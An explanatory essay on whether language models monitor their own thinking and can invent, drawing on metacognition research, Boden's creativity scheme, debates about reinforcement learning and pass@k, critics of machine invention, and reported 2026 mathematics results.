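# Whether language models have metacognition and can invent, and how to test for both

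## What do metacognition and invention mean for a language model?

Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, as when someone notices that a sum looks wrong and redoes it. Invention is producing ideas that are new, worthwhile and not merely retrieved. Psychologists and philosophers developed both concepts to describe people. In the past few years, researchers have applied them to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they disagree about how well either concept fits. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from people using one word for several abilities.

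### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest models can have more than a trillion of them. Training sets the weights in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes these stages roughly as follows.

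In pretraining, the model works through a very large collection of text, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. Formally, it maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in this sum refers to truth or doubt. It goes up when the model gives a high probability to "I'm not sure" in a place where a human author wrote those words, and the author's doubt concerned the author's memory, not the model's.

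Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from a second model that predicts human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic checker. In one common recipe, the model produces several answers to the same problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and the update favours those that did better than the rest. Reinforcement learning matters for metacognition because it can make a habit of checking more common when checking leads to right answers, whereas in pretraining the model learns such habits only from how people write.

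Many current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. This text, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input for every later token, so it works a little like scratch paper.

A language model's weights stay fixed during use. Van Duijn and colleagues write a single use of a model as $f(p) \rightarrow a$, where the model takes a prompt $p$, returns an answer $a$, and retains nothing afterwards. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the surrounding software sends the earlier turns again with each new question. A few worked examples in the prompt can change what the model does, but only while they stay in the prompt. So if a model detects an error in its own work, it has to do so in its activations (the numbers computed inside it as it processes text) or in the text it has written so far. A good idea from one conversation is also unavailable in the next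 unless a person or program saves it.

### Metacognition as a loop

Most work on metacognition starts from a psychological account, Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits thinking into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as recalling a name or reading a page. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level that tracks how the work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which can start an activity, keep it going or end it. Monitoring can exist without control, as in a "spylike" mechanism the paper mentions, which has information about a system but no power over it.

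A quiz show contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind is relying on a form of monitoring that psychologists call a feeling of knowing. People can judge fairly accurately whether they will be able to recall an answer, and they do it faster than they can recall the answer. Once the contestant has said "Helsinki", they can make a judgement of correctness, a different kind of monitoring, which is their confidence that Helsinki was right.

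Control is how the contestant uses these signals. In Nelson and Narens's account, a person who has not found the answer keeps searching memory as long as the feeling of knowing stays strong enough and the search seems worth the time. A person who has found a possible answer says it aloud if their confidence is above a threshold, which rewards or penalties can move.

Monitoring can count as metacognition even when it is inaccurate. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but then recalled only 49% of the items. In their earliest work, on pairs of numbers and words that people had just seen once, people's feelings of knowing were very consistent from one occasion to the next but had almost no value for predicting which answers they would later recognise. Nelson and Narens therefore treated people's reports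 about their own minds as data to be explained, much as an optician examines a telescope for distortions instead of simply looking through it. Language models' reports about themselves can be treated the same way.

### Confidence, its use, and introspection

The word has since spread. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no clear definition of metacognition for language models. They note that many papers use the word when a model simply reflects on an answer and then revises it. People tend to conflate at least three abilities under the name.

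One meaning of metacognition is having confidence that tracks correctness. This covers two properties, calibration and discrimination. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and says it is "70% sure" of every one is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

A model could have a signal that its answer is probably wrong but not use it. For example, it could state the answer without hedging, or hand over a program without running it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is monitoring without control.

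Introspection is a report about an internal state that is caused by that state rather than inferred from outside evidence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on questions that seem difficult may make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge. For example, a model that hedges on every question like the date of an obscure medieval treaty has learned that models often get such questions wrong, and an outsider with the same experience could have made the same prediction. To show introspection, an experimenter would have to find privileged access, meaning knowledge that the model has about itself and an equally informed outsider lacks.

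People's feelings about their own performance also rest on learned associations, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Answers that come to mind easily are often right, but that ease misleads people when they reason in a hurry. Still, the ease is a fact about the person's own processing, whereas anyone can read the wording of a question. Either kind of cue may be enough for a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but the difference matters when the questions change and the cues in the wording stop working.

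### Kinds of invention

Discussions of invention usually start with the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who defined creativity in *Creativity in a Nutshell* as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She thought it could happen in three ways.

Combining known ideas is the most familiar kind of invention, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. Producing new combinations is easy. Boden wrote that a computer "could merrily produce novel combinations till Kingdom come." It is harder to find ideas with an intelligible link that makes the combination worth having.

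Exploring a known space means finding something that an existing style of thought already allowed but nobody had noticed, such as a new sonnet or a new molecule of a known type. Boden compares this to a driver turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Changing the space means changing the style of thought itself, so that people can think what they previously could not. Geometry without Euclid's rule about parallel lines is a standard example.

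Besides these differences in how an idea comes about, Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. If a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, she has been creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden added that the girl deserves less credit if an adult had been giving her the parts of the comparison beforehand.

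It is difficult to establish that an idea was new to a language model, because its training text includes a large share of what people have published, surely including *Macbeth*. Whether an idea is new to history is easier to assess, since a thorough search of the literature gives at least some assurance that the model did not copy it. But the historical test is much harder to pass, and most human creativity would fail it.

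*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, applies Boden's scheme to methods for generating scientific ideas with models. It predicts that recombining concepts should produce combinational creativity, that systematic search should produce exploratory creativity, and that only methods that challenge established assumptions should come close to changing the conceptual space. It bases these predictions on how the methods work, not on measured results.

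Some think Boden's scheme is outdated. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that she built it around a human creator, and that its vocabulary now lets academics classify AI as sophisticated search and therefore as "not really creative". The criticism has some force, because whether an idea explored a space or changed it depends on how one defined the space beforehand. But Boden herself did not use the scheme to exclude machines. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she held that AI can model all three forms of creativity, and that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question.

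Her account also ties invention to metacognition. She observed that people both form and evaluate links between ideas. She wrote that changing the rules at random was relatively easy in the image-making programs of her day, but stating values clearly enough for the program to judge the results was hard, so a person chose among them. A system that generates without monitoring its output also leaves that choice to its users.

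### The imitation hypothesis

The main doubt about both capacities is the imitation hypothesis, the claim that a language model produces the words typical of someone who monitors their own thinking or invents, without having the process that makes those words reliable.

When a careful person writes "wait, that can't be right", they have usually noticed a real error, so the phrase is worth heeding. If the hypothesis is true, a model writes the phrase because such phrases are common at that point in similar texts, and it would be about as likely to write it if there were no error. Likewise, a model might give an old idea new names and present it in the style of a discovery, as a "novel approach".

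Liu and colleagues report a version of this view, that apparent metacognition is a by-product of copying complex patterns in the training data. The Scientific American essay *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* argues more broadly that readers mistake fluent plausibility for knowledge. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a point that both sides could accept, that similar reports in natural language can make the mechanisms behind them appear similar.

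But the hypothesis does not follow from the fact that models are pretrained to predict. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two experiments with opposite results. In one, researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could then read the state of the board from the model's activations, and when they edited this internal representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In the other, a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible streets. Training on prediction can therefore produce either a real process behind the output or a good imitation that fails under unfamiliar conditions, and ordinary test scores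 may be similar in both cases.

Consciousness is a separate question, and Liu and colleagues note that metacognition does not necessarily require it.

### Why a yes or no answer is unlikely

The hypothesis could easily be true of one ability and false of a related one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list metacognition as one of ten cognitive faculties. Instead of a single verdict, they propose to give each AI system a profile that shows where it falls, on each faculty, within the range of scores from a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. They also want secret test items and varied formats. A shallow trick should fail on some of those, so judging by results need not let imitations pass.

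Creativity is not among their ten. They doubt that anyone can isolate it objectively, because quality is highly subjective and depends heavily on the field. They suggest measuring ingredients of creativity instead, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas.

Combining known ideas can itself be divided into parts. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, gave models pairs of things with no known relationship, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The models had to connect the two by a chain of associations, draw an analogy between them, or blend them into a new concept. One model, Claude Fable 5, matched the dust mites in a mattress with the barnacles on a whale, then adapted the idea of a vacuum cleaner into a drone for grooming whales.

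How well language models combined ideas depended on the task. Across 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra, scores for association and analogy were 10 to 16 percentage points higher than for blending. The 75 human participants scored below nearly every model on each task. But about one in five of the models' inventions had two or more properties that another model also came up with, which is a reason for caution about their originality.

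It also matters whether one is testing the model alone or the whole system around it. Developers often wrap a model in ordinary code, called a harness, that keeps notes, runs programs and calls the model again with the results. If the harness runs a test that exposes an error, the whole system has monitored its work, though the model alone may not have detected the error. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, but acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

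### What depends on the answer

Both capacities affect how far people can rely on a model's work. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) distinguishes producing a correct answer from monitoring whether it is correct, and argues that a model that can do only the first is unreliable for autonomous decisions. Monitoring can also make up for some lack of skill. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a less accurate AI adviser that could better judge which of its answers were right improved the joint accuracy of human and machine.

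Misplaced confidence is most dangerous for people who cannot check a model's answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, users rely most on a model when it expresses high confidence about a topic on which they have little confidence themselves. The same article gives two possible reasons why a model might fail to express doubt. It may not detect that its information is wrong, or it may detect the error but not report it. These need different fixes, because the first is a failure of monitoring and the second is a failure to use the results of monitoring.

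Metacognition matters more as research gets harder. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that models seem to lack the skills people use to catch their own errors, and that improving these skills would make models more useful for conceptual problems. Such problems seldom have an automatic checker, so if a model offers a hundred ideas and cannot tell which are sound, a person has to read them all.

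## Why do some argue that language models cannot invent?

Some critics argue that the way language models work means they can never invent, however large they get. Others point out that the models have been trained on nearly everything written and yet, at least until recently, had invented little. This second argument can't establish that invention is impossible for such models, and it can go out of date. Some of its best-known versions date from early 2025.

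### The missing jump

Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) begins with three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, as when a computer runs a program on an input. Induction goes from many cases and their results to a rule, as when someone writes a program to fit a set of examples. Abduction starts from a surprising result and supplies a hypothesis that would explain it. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, holds that language models have mastered induction, are quickly mastering deduction, and lack the mechanism for abduction. Since scientific invention needs abduction, he concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of such invention.

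His case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's force of gravity with curved spacetime. An influential view in machine learning is that discovery is compression, the search for a short program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy objects that Einstein had almost nothing to compress, because Newton's theory already fitted the measurements. For example, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A model trained to predict these observations would have had almost no error left to reduce, so training would not have pushed it to rebuild the concepts of space and time. Zahavy thinks it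 might well have explained the drift by adding a planet like Vulcan instead.

Deduction could not have filled the gap either, because it works out what follows from axioms, and Einstein needed new axioms. In Zahavy's account, Einstein got them by imagining physical experiences. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. In a closed elevator accelerating through empty space, dropped objects would seem to fall at the same rate because the floor accelerates toward them. Someone inside could not tell this from gravity, so Einstein treated the two as the same. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, forming a hypothesis by acting on an imagined situation. Language models have only descriptions of such situations, so he recommends world models, which simulate an environment in which an agent can intervene.

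Zahavy concedes that a current model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann discarded nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Zahavy also allows that a model searching the literature could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. According to The Decoder, he also accepts that models can perform ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the known disease that best explains the symptoms, and denies only that they can invent an explanation for which language has no template yet.

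The argument has three premises: general relativity needed an axiom that neither data nor logic could supply, Einstein found it by simulating bodily experience, and language models cannot do that. Concluding that models cannot invent also requires assuming that there is no other way to reach such an axiom. Zahavy does not establish this, and how one person found an idea is weak evidence about how else it could be found.

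Zahavy's own case study suggests another way. In Newton's theory, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a coincidence. It caused no prediction error, but it was conspicuous and unexplained. In a passage Zahavy quotes, Einstein called the equal fall of all bodies an "uncommonly peculiar" law. A system that searched successful theories for unexplained coincidences could have started from this one. Language models also learn from what physicists write, not only from measurements, and Einstein himself was influenced by the physicist Ernst Mach's earlier work on which frames of reference physics should treat as special.

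Zahavy restricts the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences and reports no experiment on a model. The argument gives a decent reason to expect that formulating new axioms is hard for a system that learns from text, but it does not show that this is impossible. Researchers could test this more directly by hiding general relativity from a model and checking whether it can formulate the theory.

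### Recombination and the training distribution

An older, simpler argument is that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written, because it learns to produce text that is probable given its training text, and a really new idea is improbable given that text.

The first premise is roughly true of pretraining, but the conclusion does not follow. A model can learn a rule from examples and then produce new instances of it. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example contained that fact.

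Training on prediction may still make recombination harder than it needs to be. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with toy tasks small enough that every output could be checked for novelty, which is very hard to do for a model trained on much of the internet. In Boden's terms, two of the tasks represent combining known ideas, and two represent exploring a space.

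The simplest task works like a pun. The joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" connects spies and shoes through a word related to both, and its writer needs the punchline in mind before writing the question. In the task, each of many "parents" has a set of "children", and the model trains on triplets that give two children of the same parent and then the parent. It then has to produce new triplets of this kind. In a harder task, the model has to produce triangles, in which three items are all linked to one another. In the exploratory tasks, the model writes a jumbled list of links that form a circle or a line when put in the right order, and an answer counts as new only if the jumbling is new. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other.

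Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored poorly. In the pun task, the model has already seen both children when it has to predict the parent, so it learns the easy rule of picking whatever the two have in common. This training doesn't push it to choose a parent first and then children to match, so it has to learn which child can follow which other child, one pair at a time. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so learning by pairs takes far more data. When the researchers trained a model with 2 billion weights partly to predict all the tokens at once, without the earlier ones as clues, its score rose nearly fivefold on the pun and triangle tasks. Most of the failures under ordinary training were copies of training examples.

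This is good evidence that next-token prediction encourages models to copy rather than plan. But it concerns how much data a model needs, not the limits of what it can learn to do, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with larger training sets. They tested only small models, and only on novelty of the same kind as the training examples. They also make no claim about reinforcement learning, which is a large omission because developers use it to train current models.

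### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning rewards right answers whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. Defenders of the recombination argument therefore have to say that this training only makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already have given, a view researchers call sharpening.

The usual measure in the dispute is pass@k. A model attempts a problem $k$ times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

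$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, but pass@k with hundreds of attempts is closer to a measure of what the model can solve at all, provided that something else picks out the right attempt. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries on average has a pass@1 of 2% on it and a pass@256 of more than 99%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on mathematics problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers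 read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made solutions the base model could already produce more frequent, while losing some rare ones. By contrast, training on the written reasoning of a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

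*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply. The model typically gets eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, $p$ is probably near 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few solutions, and the loss of variety makes it worse at other problems. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems.

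They found both effects in a model with 7 billion weights. During training it became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. However, if the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is a 77% chance that 256 attempts will all fail, so it may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, though very rarely.

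*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that models learn little from such problems under many training methods. When every attempt in a group fails, none did better than the rest, so the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Cai and colleagues supplied a teacher's worked solutions for a few problems near the limit of what each model could solve, then went back to reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the version with some teaching raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Some of that gain must come from the teacher's solutions, but the result suggests that training can move the base model's limit once the model has had some initial help.

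Experiments on combining skills also suggest that earlier exposure to similar combinations matters, though the results differ on how much a model needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers first showed a model chains of two mathematical sub-problems, and reinforcement learning then extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each sub-problem separately. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model recovered a family of arithmetic patterns, such as A/B + C, that researchers had removed from its reinforcement learning problems, though its pretraining data may have included similar expressions.

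Studies of models' internals have not settled the matter either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but they could read arithmetic errors from its activations about equally well at every stage, which they take as support for sharpening. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of only about three of the 128 test problems. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but had acquired one by the end.

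*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. It cites a proof that this family of algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a right answer. The proof is correct but rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

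Training can help a model invent if it makes a valuable idea frequent enough to turn up in practice. If training raises the chance of finding a certain proof from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a pass@k test with enough attempts would show no gain, but a mathematician using the model would reasonably say that it had learned something. So even if the sharpening view is right, models may still be able to invent. The experiments also used fairly small models and problems with known answers, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest models working on open problems.

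### Frozen weights and idle time

In 2025, many people were puzzled that nobody could point to a major breakthrough by a chatbot, even though chatbots had more knowledge than any human and tens of millions of people had made serious use of them. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposes that this is because models lack two faculties. First, a model cannot learn from its own thoughts because its weights are frozen during use. Gwern knows of no major novelty produced by a person who could not form new memories. Second, a model thinks only when someone prompts it. People's minds keep working in the background, and sometimes an idea arrives about something they had not thought about for years.

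Gwern suggests that a simple loop could imitate this background thinking:

1. Software picks two items at random from a store of facts and notes.
2. A model looks for a link between them that is not obvious, such as a shared structure, a contradiction or a research question.
3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the best results to the store and drops the rest.
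5. The loop repeats, and the earlier finds are now available as ingredients.

Most pairs of facts yield no insight, so the loop would waste most of its computation. Gwern guesses from the human example that the loop might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and calls the extra cost a "daydreaming tax". Few users would pay it for an occasional insight, which may be one reason companies had not built such systems.

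This argument against machine invention applies only to the systems developers had built. Gwern says the loop would not be hard to write. A harness that keeps notes already gives the whole system a memory.

The critic is the difficult part. A store of 10,000 notes contains about 50 million pairs. Suppose one pair in a million contains a good idea, and the critic recognises all of these but wrongly approves 1% of the others. The loop would then save 50 good ideas and half a million bad ones, and go on to combine the bad ones with each other. Gwern assumes that judging is easier than generating, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. That seems right for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but a hypothesis in biology may take months of laboratory work to judge.

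### A claim with a date

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, argued more bluntly from the models' record. He wrote that language models had never done anything important and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". His reasoning seems to be that a person who knew that much and could invent would have discovered something by then, so the models, which had discovered nothing, were probably missing some ability. Wyeth said that a model would prove him wrong by producing conceptual knowledge. A proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, unless someone had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

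Demski doubted the claim of "precisely zero" and asked readers of the forum LessWrong for counterexamples. He offered a second-hand one about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist assumed that the model had found the idea online, but searched and could not find it.

The readers' examples were all open to dispute, because it was unclear how much of the insight had come from people or from the surrounding software. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a model wrote millions of programs, a few of which constructed a mathematical object of some interest to specialists. One objection was that the model was only a component of a larger search. The mathematician Robert Ghrist and two co-authors credited models with an interesting conjecture and an elegant proof of it, but the humans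 had already proved the result, and they picked the elegant proof out from many wrong ones. A Google system proposed five hypotheses to a team of biologists, and one matched their unpublished result, but the team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system.

Wyeth's claim was defensible in February 2025, but it is false now. AI models have since settled two conjectures that nobody devised for a machine to solve. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) notes that by July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

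A weaker claim, that models contribute little overall, lasted longer. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR discussed a January 2026 result in which researchers advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing. METR would have expected such technology to speed up progress considerably, and in August it was still puzzled that this had not happened. It considered whether spending might explain the differences between fields, since people had spent heavily on using models to find security vulnerabilities, and discoveries of vulnerabilities had grown disproportionately. If spending is the main reason, a small number of discoveries in another field may mostly show that few people have paid to try.

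### Answers and questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in early 2025 in *The Einstein AI model* that language models will fill the gaps between things people already know but will not start scientific revolutions. He recalls that he was an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but then a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent what was not already in a book. He thinks language models are in the same position. Developers test them on questions with known answers, whereas breakthroughs come from people who ask new questions or doubt what everyone accepts, as Copernicus did. Examples of models solving problems therefore cannot refute his argument on their own.

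Wolf anticipated the obvious counterexample, a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts. He still considered it an excellent student's answer to a question defined by the rules of Go, and told Fortune (2025) that inventing such a game is the greater challenge. He also expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said it would not count as invention.

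Wolf said this in advance, so he can't be accused of changing his standard when models prove theorems. But nearly all human science falls short of that standard. He estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year, so most scientists never produce one, and it would be odd to say that they cannot invent. In Boden's terms, he denies that models can change a conceptual space, but not that they can combine ideas or explore an existing space. His prediction also depends on how models are trained. He expects no revolutions until developers find a way to reward models for questioning what they have learned.

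Shalyt and colleagues make a similar argument about physics. They divide discoveries into new solutions or predictions (Category A), new equations or laws (Category B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity (Category C). They find AI discoveries in Categories A and B but none in C.

They also think the field is moving in the wrong direction. Physics went from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to laws like Kepler's and then to theories that rest on general principles. AI began with programs that extracted equations from data, but its most visible recent successes are systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather. Their predictions are very accurate but explain little. If the trend continues, AI may become extremely good at prediction without ever proposing a serious theory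 of quantum gravity.

This trend is weaker evidence about language models than it may appear. People built AlphaFold and GraphCast to make predictions rather than theories, and neither is a chatbot. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the trend reflects human incentives. Their example of a discovery by language models, formulas for how particles scatter, belongs to Category B, which is evidence against a general retreat from explicit laws. The absence of AI discoveries in Category C is also only weak evidence so far, because physicists rarely make them either. Shalyt and colleagues consider whether simple, testable revolutions in physics have run out for everyone, but they think it is too early to conclude that.

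Their account of what models lack is more persuasive. They cite AlphaGo's move and the two mathematical results as evidence that AI can make unexpected choices, so they do not think models lack creativity. In their view, new ideas are easy to come up with. The hard part is to estimate how much an idea would yield for the effort of pursuing it, and then to stay with an unpopular one for years. Top physicists have a feel for this that they seldom write down, so models have little to learn it from.

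A physics result from February 2026 fits that account. According to Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem and a model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions. Models may learn to pose good questions by solving hard ones, since a solver usually has to invent smaller problems along the way, and reinforcement learning can reward that when it leads to a checkable answer. But no comparable automatic reward exists for a question whose value becomes clear only after ten years.

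## What have models discovered, and whose ideas were they?

In the second half of 2026, language models solved open problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. Models can therefore produce new results, at least where a computer can check them, but it is less clear how much of the invention is theirs. A discovery involves choosing a problem, finding the key idea, working out the details and checking them. A model may have done everything except choose the problem, or may only have worked out the details, and the announcement can read much the same either way.

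Checking is the easiest part of the work to attribute, because many of these proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For the other parts, outsiders mostly rely on people's reports of their own work.

### OpenAI's October release

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematics problems. It said there had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the company's description that the model found the solutions, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then translated them into Lean.

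Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results from an unreleased model, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. Almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to.

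*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which the group Paradigm 3 published four days after the release, is the most useful review of it. They report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so its 372 successes were roughly 9% of the total. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

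People posed the problems behind these results, and the model seems to have supplied both the main ideas and the details. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot rule out that the other prompts contained hints. But it is hard to believe that the company's staff had good hints for 4,000 open problems.

Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, because a single failing case can refute a general claim and a fast machine can try many candidates.

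*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern in a broader count. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

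Mentions measure how famous a problem is, not how deep, but the ranking doesn't depend on which problems OpenAI chose to announce. It also gives a clearer answer than METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which concluded in August that mathematics had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark.

### What was new in the October proofs

Leech and colleagues wrote entries on individual results and included a line on the originality of each. The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along the edge of the strip, and that sliver narrows with height.

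OpenAI's model proved that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the predicted number by at most about $x^{7/8}$.

Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on originality, though they put a question mark after it. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain divisors, but its stated contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

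These judgements are compatible. The proof is an excellent example of the kind of creativity that Boden describes as combining known ideas. Specialists had both methods available and a very strong reason to connect them, but had not done so. Dismissing the result as recombination would mean dismissing a lot of admired human mathematics too. It is less certain who deserves credit for this proof than for the other results, though, because OpenAI said that it did not come from the company's standard procedure.

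Another entry is about whether any algorithm could decide, for every equation like $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. To extend that result to fractions, they had wanted a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. This approach looks more like Boden's exploration. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

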